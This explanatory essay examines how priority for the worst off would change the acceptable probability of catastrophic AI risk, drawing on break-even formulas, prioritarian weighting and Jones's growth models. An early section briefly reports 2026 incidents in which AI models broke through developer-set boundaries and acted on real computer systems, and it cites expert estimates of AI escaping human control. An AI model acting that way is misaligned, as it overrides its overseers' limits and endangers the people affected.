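# Priority to the worst off when setting acceptable levels of catastrophic AI risk

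## What makes a level of catastrophic AI risk acceptable?

The acceptable level of catastrophic AI risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which it would still be right to go ahead with a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system for the sake of its benefits. Going ahead will probably bring large gains, for example in medicine and science, but may end in disaster. Holding back gives up those gains to avoid some or all of the risk. On some moral theories, the right choice depends on the size of the gains and the disaster, and also to a great extent on who gains and who is most exposed, who may be different people. Prioritarians give extra weight to the interests of people who are badly off, and the political philosopher John Rawls put the least advantaged first in judging a society's economic arrangements. Concern for badly off people can be a reason for caution, but it can also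 be a reason to go ahead, since they may have the most to gain from a new technology.

A catastrophe here means an event that kills a very large number of people or permanently ruins their lives, with human extinction as the extreme case. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted the possible causes into four groups: people who use AI to do harm deliberately, such as by engineering a pandemic; races between companies or states that push them to deploy unsafe systems; accidents inside the organisations that build AI; and AI systems that humans lose control of. They counted a permanent dystopia alongside extinction because humanity could not recover from either.

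Loss of control was long the most speculative of these. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence from before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities for it. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) recount several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke through the boundaries their developers had set and acted against real computer systems. Those incidents fell well short of a catastrophe, but part of the worry is now documented rather than theoretical.

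Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security practitioners, most of whom had served in government. The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, though the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. According to *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of the results, 40% saw at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe by 2050, defined as at least 10 million deaths. Of those who gave both an estimate and a limit, 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept. Together, these figures suggest that many respondents set their limit below 5%. The researchers recruited through professional networks, so the sample probably leans towards people who already thought AI was an important policy issue.

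Some of the people who build the technology are at least as worried. A leading researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In the open statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies said that AI could make the future dramatically better, but that its capabilities may advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. All these probabilities are personal judgements about an event that has never happened, and they differ widely.

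### Who is exposed, who benefits and who decides

A bare probability leaves out who would bear the risk. Ethicists of risk therefore separate three roles: being exposed to the risk, benefiting from the activity that creates it, and deciding whether the activity goes ahead. Hermansson and Hansson (2007), in *A Three-Party Model Tool for Ethical Risk Analysis*, built a method around these roles, and Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, set out a three-step procedure. The analyst first lists the people concerned and their roles. One person may have several roles, so the analyst next picks out the combinations that are ethically troubling. Finally, the analyst weighs risk against benefit for each individual and examines how both are distributed across the population, along with questions of rights and power. Hansson meant this procedure to supplement, not replace,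 the usual study of probabilities and severities.

The people who decide to take a risk, those who stand to benefit and those exposed to it can be very different groups. In 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had to judge how likely an atomic explosion was to set the air on fire and kill every living thing, and whether to carry on with the bomb despite that chance, according to the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. A handful of people made the decision with a benefit to one side of a war in view, but the risk fell on everyone alive, including people who had never heard of either side.

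The pattern is similar with AI. The heads of an AI company make the decisions and stand to profit, and they are exposed like everyone else if the catastrophe is extinction. An office worker who uses AI every day benefits and is exposed, but has almost no say. A farmer in a region where few people use AI may be exposed without benefiting or having any say, since an engineered pandemic would reach that region too. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

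The decision may also rest with fewer people than it seems. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that where several groups could each release a dangerous system, the least cautious group can decide for all of them, even if most of the others think the risk too high. People who decide also tend to have a particular benefit in mind. The respondents in the national security survey named the risk of catastrophe they would accept to maintain American leadership in AI. These officials were weighing a benefit to their own country against deaths that could fall anywhere. Americans at large, who are exposed to the risk and may benefit but mostly do not decide, also lean towards caution. In the poll behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), they wanted to slow AI development without stopping it.

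### The break-even risk

Risk analysts usually start without these distinctions. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that they often use "risk" to mean the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be. The formal model behind this practice is expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For the choice between going ahead and holding back, the model gives a break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the two options have equal expected utility.

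Count the status quo as zero and suppose for now that holding back preserves it. If the system succeeds, the world gains an amount G. If it causes a catastrophe, the world loses an amount L. With p as the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of going ahead is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

Going ahead is better than holding back when this is above zero. Moving the terms that contain p to one side turns the condition into G > p × (G + L), which gives

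p < G / (G + L).

A gain of 10 against a loss of 90 gives a break-even risk of 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, because the expected gain (0.9 × 10) and the expected loss (0.1 × 90) are then both 9. At a 5% risk, going ahead is worth 9.5 − 4.5 = 5 more than holding back, and at 20% it is worth 10 less. The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of gain to loss, so it is the same for a gain of 1 against a loss of 9. Doubling the gain to 20 raises it to about 18%, and doubling the loss to 180 instead lowers it to about 5%.

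Holding back may not remove the danger, though. *Pacing the Frontier* stresses that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and if one developer stops, a competitor may carry on. Suppose that holding back leaves a probability q of the same catastrophe and otherwise keeps the status quo. The break-even risk then rises to (G + q × L) / (G + L). With the same gain and loss as before and a q of 5%, it is 14.5%. A developer who believes that others will build the system anyway can therefore justify to itself taking a good deal of risk, and its competitors can reason the same way about it.

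Holding back also does harm, even when it removes the danger. AI systems already do useful work in healthcare, scientific research and education. If a more powerful system would bring a cure for some disease forward by five years, holding back harms the patients who die in those five years. The formula includes them, because their extra years of life are part of G, but the word "gain" is misleading because it suggests comforts added to lives that are already going well. Many people also think killing is worse than letting die and might want a stricter limit for that reason, but the formula doesn't include that distinction.

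It also leaves open how to add up gains and losses that fall to different people, since G and L are totals. Suppose there are ten people. In one version, each gains 1 if the system succeeds and loses 9 in a catastrophe. In another, one person gains 10 from success and loses nothing in a catastrophe, while each of the other nine gains nothing from success and loses 10 in a catastrophe. Both versions have a total gain of 10 and a total loss of 90, so simple addition gives both a break-even risk of 10%. At that risk, nine people in the second version face a 10% chance of losing 10 for a benefit that goes entirely to someone else.

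### Four ways of counting people

According to utilitarianism, the better outcome is the one with the greater sum of well-being, no matter who has it. A person's well-being level measures how well her whole life goes, on a scale that allows comparison with other people's lives. Economists call any rule that ranks outcomes by combining everyone's well-being levels a social welfare function, and the utilitarian sum is the simplest.

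*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) discusses a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel that illustrates the alternatives. A parent has two children, one healthy and happy, the other with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city where the other child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the handicapped child would from the city.

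Suppose, for illustration, that the healthy child is at level 64 and the handicapped child at 16, and that the suburb would raise the healthy child by 17, to 81. A utilitarian would have the family move to the city if it would raise the handicapped child by more than 17, and to the suburb otherwise.

Prioritarianism is the view that the same benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, though not infinitely more. A prioritarian applies a weighting function to each person's level of well-being and adds up the results. The function always rises, but less and less steeply, as the square root does. If the family moves to the suburb, the total is √81 + √16 = 9 + 4 = 13. If it moves to the city and the handicapped child gains 9, the total is √64 + √25 = 8 + 5, which is also 13. With this weighting, 9 units for the worse-off child count as much as 17 for the better-off child.

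Leximin gives the worst off absolute priority. It compares the lowest position in each outcome and moves to the next lowest only if those tie. The lowest position is 16 in the suburb and higher in the city, so leximin favours the city however small the gain there.

| Gain to the handicapped child in the city (the healthy child would gain 17 in the suburb) | Utilitarianism | Prioritarianism, square root | Leximin |
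|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | City | City | City |
| 12 | Suburb | City | City |
| 4 | Suburb | Suburb | City |

Rawls's difference principle resembles leximin but applies more narrowly. It requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged group, so it covers a society's institutions and not a single family's choice of where to live. Suppose a society must choose between a tax system that leaves its richer class at 64 and its poorer class at 25, and one that leaves them at 81 and 26. The difference principle favors the second, despite the wider gap, because the poorer class does better. Whether the principle applies to a gamble on catastrophe depends on the rest of Rawls's theory.

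For prioritarians, well-being itself has less and less moral importance as people become better off. Parfit compared this to the way resources bring less and less well-being as people get richer, and the two ideas are easy to confuse. Utilitarians favour giving an extra hundred dollars to a poor person over a rich one because it usually does the poor person more good. The well-being scale already takes this into account, since each unit on it is an equal benefit, whoever receives it. Parfit thought that how fast the importance should fall is a matter of judgement, and prioritarianism itself does not supply a rate. The square root is one choice among many, and a steeper or gentler curve would move the tipping point in the example away from 9.

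### Being badly off and being worse off than others

Nagel called the move to the city an egalitarian decision. Parfit thought this label conflated two ideas. An egalitarian, in his sense, believes that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. On what he called the Priority View, or prioritarianism, that comparison does not matter in itself. A benefit to the handicapped child matters more because his life is going badly, and it would matter just as much if he had no healthy sibling. Parfit compared this to the way people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down.

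Egalitarians of this kind and prioritarians disagree about cases in which somebody loses and nobody gains. Suppose a disaster strikes only people who are well off and brings them down to everyone else's level. This removes the inequality, so the egalitarian has to say that the disaster was an improvement in at least one respect. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. Most egalitarians also care about how much well-being there is, so they can consistently hold that the disaster was terrible overall. Some accept the implication. Larry Temkin, for example, agreed that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which only some people are, but added that equality is not all that matters. On the prioritarian view, a catastrophe that makes everyone equally wretched is not an improvement in any respect.

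Prioritarianism also applies across borders without further argument. Some egalitarians object only to inequality within a single community, so they may not object to the gap between an AI company's shareholders and a farmer on another continent. For a prioritarian, the farmer's claim depends on how well his life goes, not on where he lives or his relation to the shareholders.

In *Relative Priority*, the philosopher Lara Buchak defends a position between Parfit's two. She agrees with prioritarians that inequality is not bad in itself, but holds that the good of worse-off people weighs more because they are worse off than others, whatever their absolute level. Her view and Parfit's Priority View can differ about a catastrophe. Suppose everyone starts at the same level and a disaster would lower everyone equally. Buchak's view gives nobody's losses extra weight, because nobody is worse off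 than anybody else before or after. On the Priority View, each further loss matters more as people sink, even though they all sink together.

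## What limits on AI risk have been proposed, and do they ask who bears the risk?

Companies, researchers and economists have proposed several kinds of limits on catastrophic AI risk. Some restrict an AI system's capabilities, some set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, and others calculate that maximum from the value of economic growth and human life. Most compare total harm with total benefit, and few account for whether the people exposed to the harm are the ones who benefit.

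### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that would raise the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01%. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safety measures. The same company might require much tighter security for any model that can guide a novice through making such a weapon.

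*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compared capability thresholds with risk thresholds, drawing on practice in other industries. At the time, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks built on capability thresholds. No leading company appeared to have a clear limit on the likelihood and severity of harm it would accept. At a summit in Seoul that year, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could base these on capabilities, risk estimates or other measures. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to take measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but doesn't specify what probability would be too high.

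Capabilities are easier to measure than risks. A developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but the risk also depends on how many people want to use the weapon, whether they can get the model, and how well society is prepared. There is little data from past incidents, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a low estimate. But a capability threshold set without considering how likely harm is may be far too strict or far too lax. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a capability could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold where the estimated risk would exceed the acceptable level. They thought regulators should ideally choose that level, since the harm falls largely on people outside the company.

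Koessler and colleagues wrote that choosing an acceptable level of risk requires deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safety measures should count, and how cautious to be when estimates are uncertain. They did not list how the harms and benefits are distributed. They did observe that risk thresholds lean towards a principle of utility, and that the people who design them can also build in fairness. For example, American oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter limits near schools and hospitals. But they did not work out an equivalent for AI.

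Google's AI principles of 2018 set a limit on risk that did not depend on who bore it. Where there was a material risk of harm, Google undertook to proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". A system that made a few people very rich and put everyone else in slight danger could pass that test if the gains were large enough.

Some apparently technical choices also affect whose harms are counted. One example definition from Koessler and colleagues would cover only harms that come directly from developing or using a model. It would include the victims of an AI-assisted attack but exclude workers who lose their jobs to AI. Another choice is whether to measure the total risk or only the increase a new model causes. Measuring only the increase lets each company treat its competitors' models as part of the background, though the people exposed face the combined risk.

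### Limits stated as a probability

Individual researchers have been more willing to name numbers, which range from zero to the 97% that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended on certain assumptions. In most engineering, the remaining risk is acceptable once a system is reliable enough. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), at the strict end of the range, argues that no level of reliability is enough when humanity's whole future is at risk, because a permanent failure cannot be tolerated even once. It recommends that reliability keep improving, from 99.9% to 99.99% and so on.

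Taken literally, a limit of zero would rule out almost everything. The mathematician Olle Häggström points out that even crossing a street has a minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. For example, a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. Häggström (2025) concludes in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that some probability above 10⁻³⁰ must be acceptable, though he declines to say which.

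Hendrycks and colleagues suggested reducing existential risk from AI to a negligible level, such as under 0.001% per century, because extinction is permanent and because the risk, unlike the side effects of a new drug, is global. Some technologists say that with every year of delay, humanity loses a galaxy it could have settled. Hendrycks and colleagues replied that humanity would lose all of the galaxies if it went extinct, so even someone who cares mainly about the distant future should accept the delay.

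Under the break-even formula, a limit of 0.001% makes sense if the loss is about 100,000 times the gain, which is easier to believe if the loss includes all future generations. In comparing AI with a drug, Hendrycks and colleagues argued from the number of people exposed, and their limit would be the same if everyone stood to gain equally. The comparison could also support a point about distribution, because a patient who takes a drug usually bears its side effects and hopes for its benefits, whereas many people exposed to AI might gain little from it.

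The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept, and puts his own at 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that humanity faces many dangers even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving us from them is worth a 2% risk. The argument depends on how much AI would reduce those dangers. Lowering the chance of extinction from other causes by three percentage points would outweigh the 2% risk even if AI brought no other benefit, but lowering it by half a point would leave 1.5 points of added risk that needed some other justification.

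Häggström makes two points that apply to any such number. The first is that a small probability can still mean many deaths. If releasing a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls a lot of corpses for a single technical product. He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. The second is that the result of multiplying can depend entirely on who is counted. Including the 10¹⁶ people who might one day live on Earth raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. Häggström finds counting future people a distraction, because he thinks the danger to people already alive is reason enough to act.

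An expected number of deaths also does not show who is at risk. The figure is 8,000 whether everyone alive faces a one-in-a-million chance of dying or 8,000 particular people are certain to die.

His other point is that risk accumulates over releases when the limit applies to each model. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every competitor's models. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98ⁿ. After 10 releases, the probability of extinction is about 18%, and after 35 it passes 50%. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each model would have to stay below about 0.06%. A limit for a whole period, like the one that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, avoids this problem, but somebody then has to divide the permitted risk between companies. If the first companies to release a model use all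 of it, later ones have none left, even if their systems would do more for people who are badly off.

Some critics reject such limits altogether. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that governments need to justify burdensome policies to the people who bear the burdens, especially when those fall unevenly. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would require companies and users to give up a benefit because of a speculative risk. This objection concerns how the burdens of caution are distributed. The harms of going ahead can be just as uneven, and those who would impose them owe the same justification. Poor estimates also don't justify treating a risk as zero. Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it.

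### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The economist Charles Jones derived limits on AI risk from standard assumptions about growth and the value of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), an imaginary social planner who wants to maximise total expected well-being decides how long to run a powerful AI. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption by 10% but brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, as soon as the planner chooses the number of years.

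Let u(c) be the well-being that a person gets each year from consuming an amount c, and let death count as zero. Let g be the growth rate and δ the yearly chance of extinction. Running the AI a little longer risks losing u(c) with probability δ. It also raises consumption by g × c, and each extra unit of consumption is worth the slope of the curve, u′(c). The planner should stop when the expected loss equals the gain:

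δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, based on the values economists place on reducing the risk of death, and an average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about 6. With growth of 10% and a 1% chance of extinction each year, g/δ is 10, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten years of consumption. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, g/δ is 5, and the planner never turns the AI on because a year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption.

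How far consumption has to rise before the value of life reaches 10 depends on the shape of the utility function. Jones compares two kinds. With today's average American consumption set to 1, the logarithmic function is

u(c) = 6 + log c.

Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and there is no upper limit. The other kind has a ceiling. Economists describe how quickly it flattens with a number, called the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which is 1 for the logarithm. When this curvature is 2, the function is

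u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

People today are at 6, and no amount of consumption can take them above 7.

With the logarithmic function, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years of running the AI, so Jones's planner would accept a 33% total risk of human extinction for a 67% chance of that wealth. With a curvature of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner stops after 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk. With a curvature of 3, the risk falls to 2%.

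### Why longer lives raise the limit

Jones then built a richer model, in which the planner chooses once between adopting the AI permanently and never adopting it. Adopting it brings a one-off risk of extinction, and without it consumption still grows by 2% a year. The highest risk the planner would accept depends on the curvature, how much growth the AI brings and whether it also saves lives.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
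|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The break-even formula can be used to check the case of infinite consumption with a curvature of 2. Going from 6 to the ceiling of 7 is a gain of 1, and dying is a loss of 6, so the break-even risk would be 1/(1 + 6), or about 14%, if holding back meant no growth. But ordinary growth would close half of the gap to the ceiling anyway, after discounting, which lowers the break-even risk to 7.1%. Infinite wealth is therefore worth little more to this planner than growth of 10%.

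A lower death rate makes much more difference. Jones supposes that AI cures enough diseases to cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value as people become richer, and they are in the same units as the years a catastrophe would destroy. In his model, the lower death rate makes a successful future worth a third more, which would justify a risk of up to 25% even if consumption never grew. With 10% growth as well, the limit is 29.0% for a curvature of 2 and 26.5% for a curvature of 3.

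Some of the people who gain from the lower death rate have not been born yet. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so the population grows faster when fewer people die, and the planner counts the well-being of the additional people. The effect is largest when the planner hardly discounts the future. In one such case, with infinite consumption and a curvature of 2, the acceptable risk is 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate and 91.2% if AI halves it. A person who is alive now and cares only about people alive now has no reason to accept a limit that depends on benefits to a large future population.

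Jones also mentions an objection to his way of counting deaths. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse. Researchers call this preference for avoiding many deaths at once, even when the expected number of deaths is the same, catastrophe aversion. It would lead to lower limits than those in the table.

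### One person standing in for everyone

Everybody in these models has the same consumption, enjoys the same growth and dies in the same catastrophe. The number of people therefore drops out of the equation for the stopping point, and the calculation is about one representative person. But Jones wrote that people with low incomes, in poor countries or in the United States, would be more willing than rich people to gamble with their lives to reach a much higher standard of living.

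His formula shows how large these differences can be. This example uses the curvature of 2, growth of 10% and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, and assumes that growth raises everyone's consumption at the same rate. A year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, so people who start with different levels of consumption would stop the AI at different times.

| Starting consumption, compared with the American average | Value of a year of life, in years of own consumption | Total extinction risk the person would accept |
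|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.5 | 11% |
| The same | 6 | 4% |
| Double | 13 | 0% |

The richest person, with double the average, would never turn the AI on. Applying the average person's 4% limit to all three would expose the richest to a danger she would refuse, and would stop the growth before the poorest would want it to end.

The gap widens as people get poorer. Living standards in the United States are about 50 times those in the least developed countries. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2%, the average American would refuse to run the AI at all, even with the logarithmic function. With the same function, someone at a fiftieth of the American average would run it for 29 years and accept a total risk of 44%. The function with a curvature of 2 cannot describe this person's choice, because it assigns negative well-being to anyone whose living standard is below a seventh of the American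 average, which implies that they would be better off dead. Jones fitted the function to average Americans, and it does not work for the people whose interests matter most to a prioritarian.

All of this assumes that the growth reaches the poor. If AI makes its owners richer but leaves a farmer's income unchanged, she has nothing to gain from the growth and would accept no risk for it. Unequal gains also matter to a utilitarian. In the simple case where infinite consumption raises people from 6 to 7, the break-even risk is about 14% if everyone shares in it. If only half the population does, the average gain per person falls from 1 to 0.5, and the break-even risk falls to about 8%.

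The curvature in Jones's model describes only how much good an extra dollar does a person, so it is not a form of priority for the poor. Everyone in the model is equally well off, so a prioritarian weighting function could not favour one person over another.

### Extensions of the model

*An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (Houlden, 2024) adds to Jones's simple model economic growth of 2% a year even when the AI is off, and the option to pause to make the AI safer. Ordinary growth weakens the case for taking risks. In one version, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15, and in another the planner no longer used it. A six-month pause that cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% was often not worth the wait, because it delayed the growth from AI. In some cases with a less sharply curved utility function, the pause was worthwhile and raised the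 value of the future by as much as 3.27%. Houlden, too, gives everyone the same gain from growth and the same loss from delay, even though a six-month wait harms someone who would die during it far more than someone who would get richer a little later.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reached much stricter limits. Their planner compares growth of 1.75% a year without advanced AI to much faster growth with it. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30%, the planner discounts the future by 3% a year, and the curvature of utility is 1.5. Under these assumptions, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is 45% with logarithmic utility and about 0.001% with a curvature of 2.

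These low figures depend heavily on the zero point of the utility scale. Jones chose his so that the value of life matched what Americans pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner put zero at the minimum a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. People that far above subsistence are already very close to the ceiling of the utility function, so more growth does them almost no good. That ratio is hard to believe, and if people consumed 50 times the minimum, the same formula would give a limit of about 9%. The true limit may well be low, but 0.28% is not a reliable estimate of it.

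Another of their results shows how a limit can shift risk onto people who have no part in the decision. With the same assumptions, the planner would accept an AI that was certain to cause extinction, as long as the extinction came at least 196 years after the AI took over. At a discount rate of 3%, a year of life that far away counts for about 0.3% of a year of life today. Everyone alive now would enjoy the growth, and all the harm would fall on people who have not been born.

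Growiec and Prettner are unusual in writing down a social welfare function with a parameter for how much inequality matters. The function ranges from a utilitarian sum to a form they call Rawlsian, which counts only the person who consumes least. They use it to describe what an AI in charge of the economy might aim for. An AI with the Rawlsian aim, for instance, would redistribute consumption until everyone had the same amount. But they set inequality aside when they calculate acceptable risks, so their figures don't show how concern for the worst off would change the limit. They argue that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the actual decision, and that such people seem exceptionally willing to take existential risks. They therefore treat the higher limits from the logarithmic function as a rough picture of what may happen in practice, rather than of what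 would be best.

### How much to spend on safety

A limit on risk is only one way to respond to the danger. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and calculates how much it is worth paying to make it safer. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a roughly 0.3% risk of death.

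Whether to spend anything depends on how effectively spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of that removable part. After allowing for the ten-year wait, avoiding the removable part is worth about 0.6 of a year's output. Spending is worthwhile if this value, multiplied by the effectiveness of a year's output (0.5) and by the number of years (10), is greater than 1. Here the product is 3, but if the risk were 0.1%, it would be 0.3 and the best amount to spend would be nothing.

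In the main case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of the simulations, where the risk was small or hard to reduce, and at least 1% in about two-thirds. All these figures ignore future generations, and including one as large as the present population raises the main figure to 29.5%.

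The representative person is still an average American. If a life is valued at $5 million instead of $10 million, the best amount to spend drops from 15.8% to 8.3% of output. Governments in poorer countries usually put a lower money value on a life, and in Jones's earlier model the value of life falls relative to consumption as people get poorer. Applying the method country by country would therefore give poorer countries a lower spending target, even though a catastrophe would be just as likely to kill their people.

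The calculation also doesn't settle who should pay. Jones notes that AI companies' actions have huge effects on outsiders, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would put part of the cost on those who create the risk and expect to profit from it. Funding the research from general taxation would spread the cost over everyone, including people who gain nothing from AI.

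## How does extra weight for the worse off change the acceptable risk?

Giving extra weight to people who are badly off tends to lower the acceptable risk of catastrophe, because a catastrophe pushes people down to levels where each unit of well-being counts for more. But it raises the acceptable risk when enough of the benefit from AI goes to people who are already among the worst off.

### The weighted break-even risk

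A prioritarian who faces a gamble has to combine the weighting function with probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) describes several ways to do so. In the one used here, the prioritarian weights each person's well-being in each outcome and adds up the weighted levels, then multiplies each outcome's total by its probability and sums the results to get expected weighted well-being. One alternative is to weight each person's expected well-being instead, which can give different answers.

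Let W₀ be the total weighted well-being if we hold back, W₁ the total if the AI system succeeds, and W₂ the total in a catastrophe. Going ahead is better when

(1 − p) × W₁ + p × W₂ > W₀, or p < (W₁ − W₀) / (W₁ − W₂).

This is the earlier formula, G / (G + L), with the gain and the loss in weighted units.

Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one at level 80 and the other at level 4. Success adds 20 to everyone in one group and leaves the other group unchanged. A catastrophe takes everyone to 0. Because the groups are the same size, we can calculate as if each contained one person. For a utilitarian, the gain is 20 and the loss is 84, so the break-even risk is 20/104, or 19.2%, whichever group gains.

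With the square root as the weighting function, holding back is worth √80 + √4 = 10.94. If the better-off group gains, success is worth √100 + √4 = 12. The weighted gain is 1.06 against a weighted loss of 10.94, so the break-even risk falls to 8.8%. If the worse-off group gains, success is worth √80 + √24 = 13.84. The weighted gain is 2.90, so the break-even risk is 20.9%, slightly above the utilitarian figure.

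Suppose that the catastrophe strikes only the worse-off group, while the better-off group gets the gain if all goes well. The worse-off people have little to lose, so the total loss is just 4. A utilitarian would therefore accept a risk of up to 20/24, or 83%, of ruining them for other people's benefit. For the prioritarian, the weighted loss is √4 = 2 against a weighted gain of 1.06, which gives a limit of about 35%. This is less than half the utilitarian limit, but many people would find it outrageous to take a one-in-three chance of destroying the poor to enrich the rich. A prioritarian of this kind still lets a large gain to well-off people outweigh a small loss to badly off people, and the formula includes no test of whether the victims gain anything.

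| Who gains (20 in total) | Who falls to 0 in a catastrophe | Utilitarian limit | Prioritarian limit, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better-off group | Everyone | 19.2% | 8.8% |
| Worse-off group | Everyone | 19.2% | 20.9% |
| Both groups, 10 each | Everyone | 19.2% | 17.3% |
| Better-off group | Worse-off group | 83.3% | 34.5% |
| Worse-off group | Better-off group | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Worse-off group | Worse-off group | 83.3% | 59.2% |

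Giving extra weight to the worse off raises the acceptable risk whenever the average unit gained has more weight than the average unit lost. In a catastrophe that strikes everyone, the average unit lost has a weight of 0.130. If the worse-off group rises from 4 to 24 units, the average unit gained has a weight of 0.145, so the acceptable risk rises slightly. If the better-off group rises from 80 to 100 units instead, the average unit gained has a weight of 0.053, and the acceptable risk falls sharply.

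If everyone who stands to gain or lose starts at the same level, priority always lowers the limit, because the units they might gain lie higher on the curve than the units they might lose. The last row of the table is an awkward case, involving only the worse-off group. The gamble is good for its members on average at any risk up to 83%, but the prioritarian would stop them from taking it at any risk above 59%.

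The figures also depend on how far the catastrophe lowers people's well-being. A well-being level measures a whole life, and someone who dies in a catastrophe at 50 keeps the good years she has already had. Suppose the catastrophe halves everyone's level, to 40 and 2. The utilitarian limit is then 32%. The prioritarian limit is 25% if the better-off group gains and 47% if the worse-off group does. In the second case, priority raises the limit by 15 percentage points, compared with less than 2 when everyone falls to zero. The difference is larger because the last few units above zero carry the most weight, and people now keep some of them.

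### Money, caution and moral priority

A more sharply bent curve also lowered the acceptable risk in Jones's model, but that curve bent because extra money is worth less to people the more they have. A person's attitude to risk can also bend the curve. Suppose someone at level 64 can take a gamble with an even chance of ending up at 100 or 36. Her expected level would rise to 68, but she may still turn the gamble down if she minds the possible loss of 28 more than she values the possible gain of 36. Under the square root curve, the gamble is exactly as good as staying at 64, since (√100 + √36)/2 = 8 = √64.

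Moral priority applies even when nobody faces any risk. If a doctor can give the same certain increase in well-being to either a patient whose well-being is at 4 or one whose well-being is at 80, a prioritarian would choose the patient at 4. Neither the declining value of money nor anyone's dislike of gambling is a reason for that choice.

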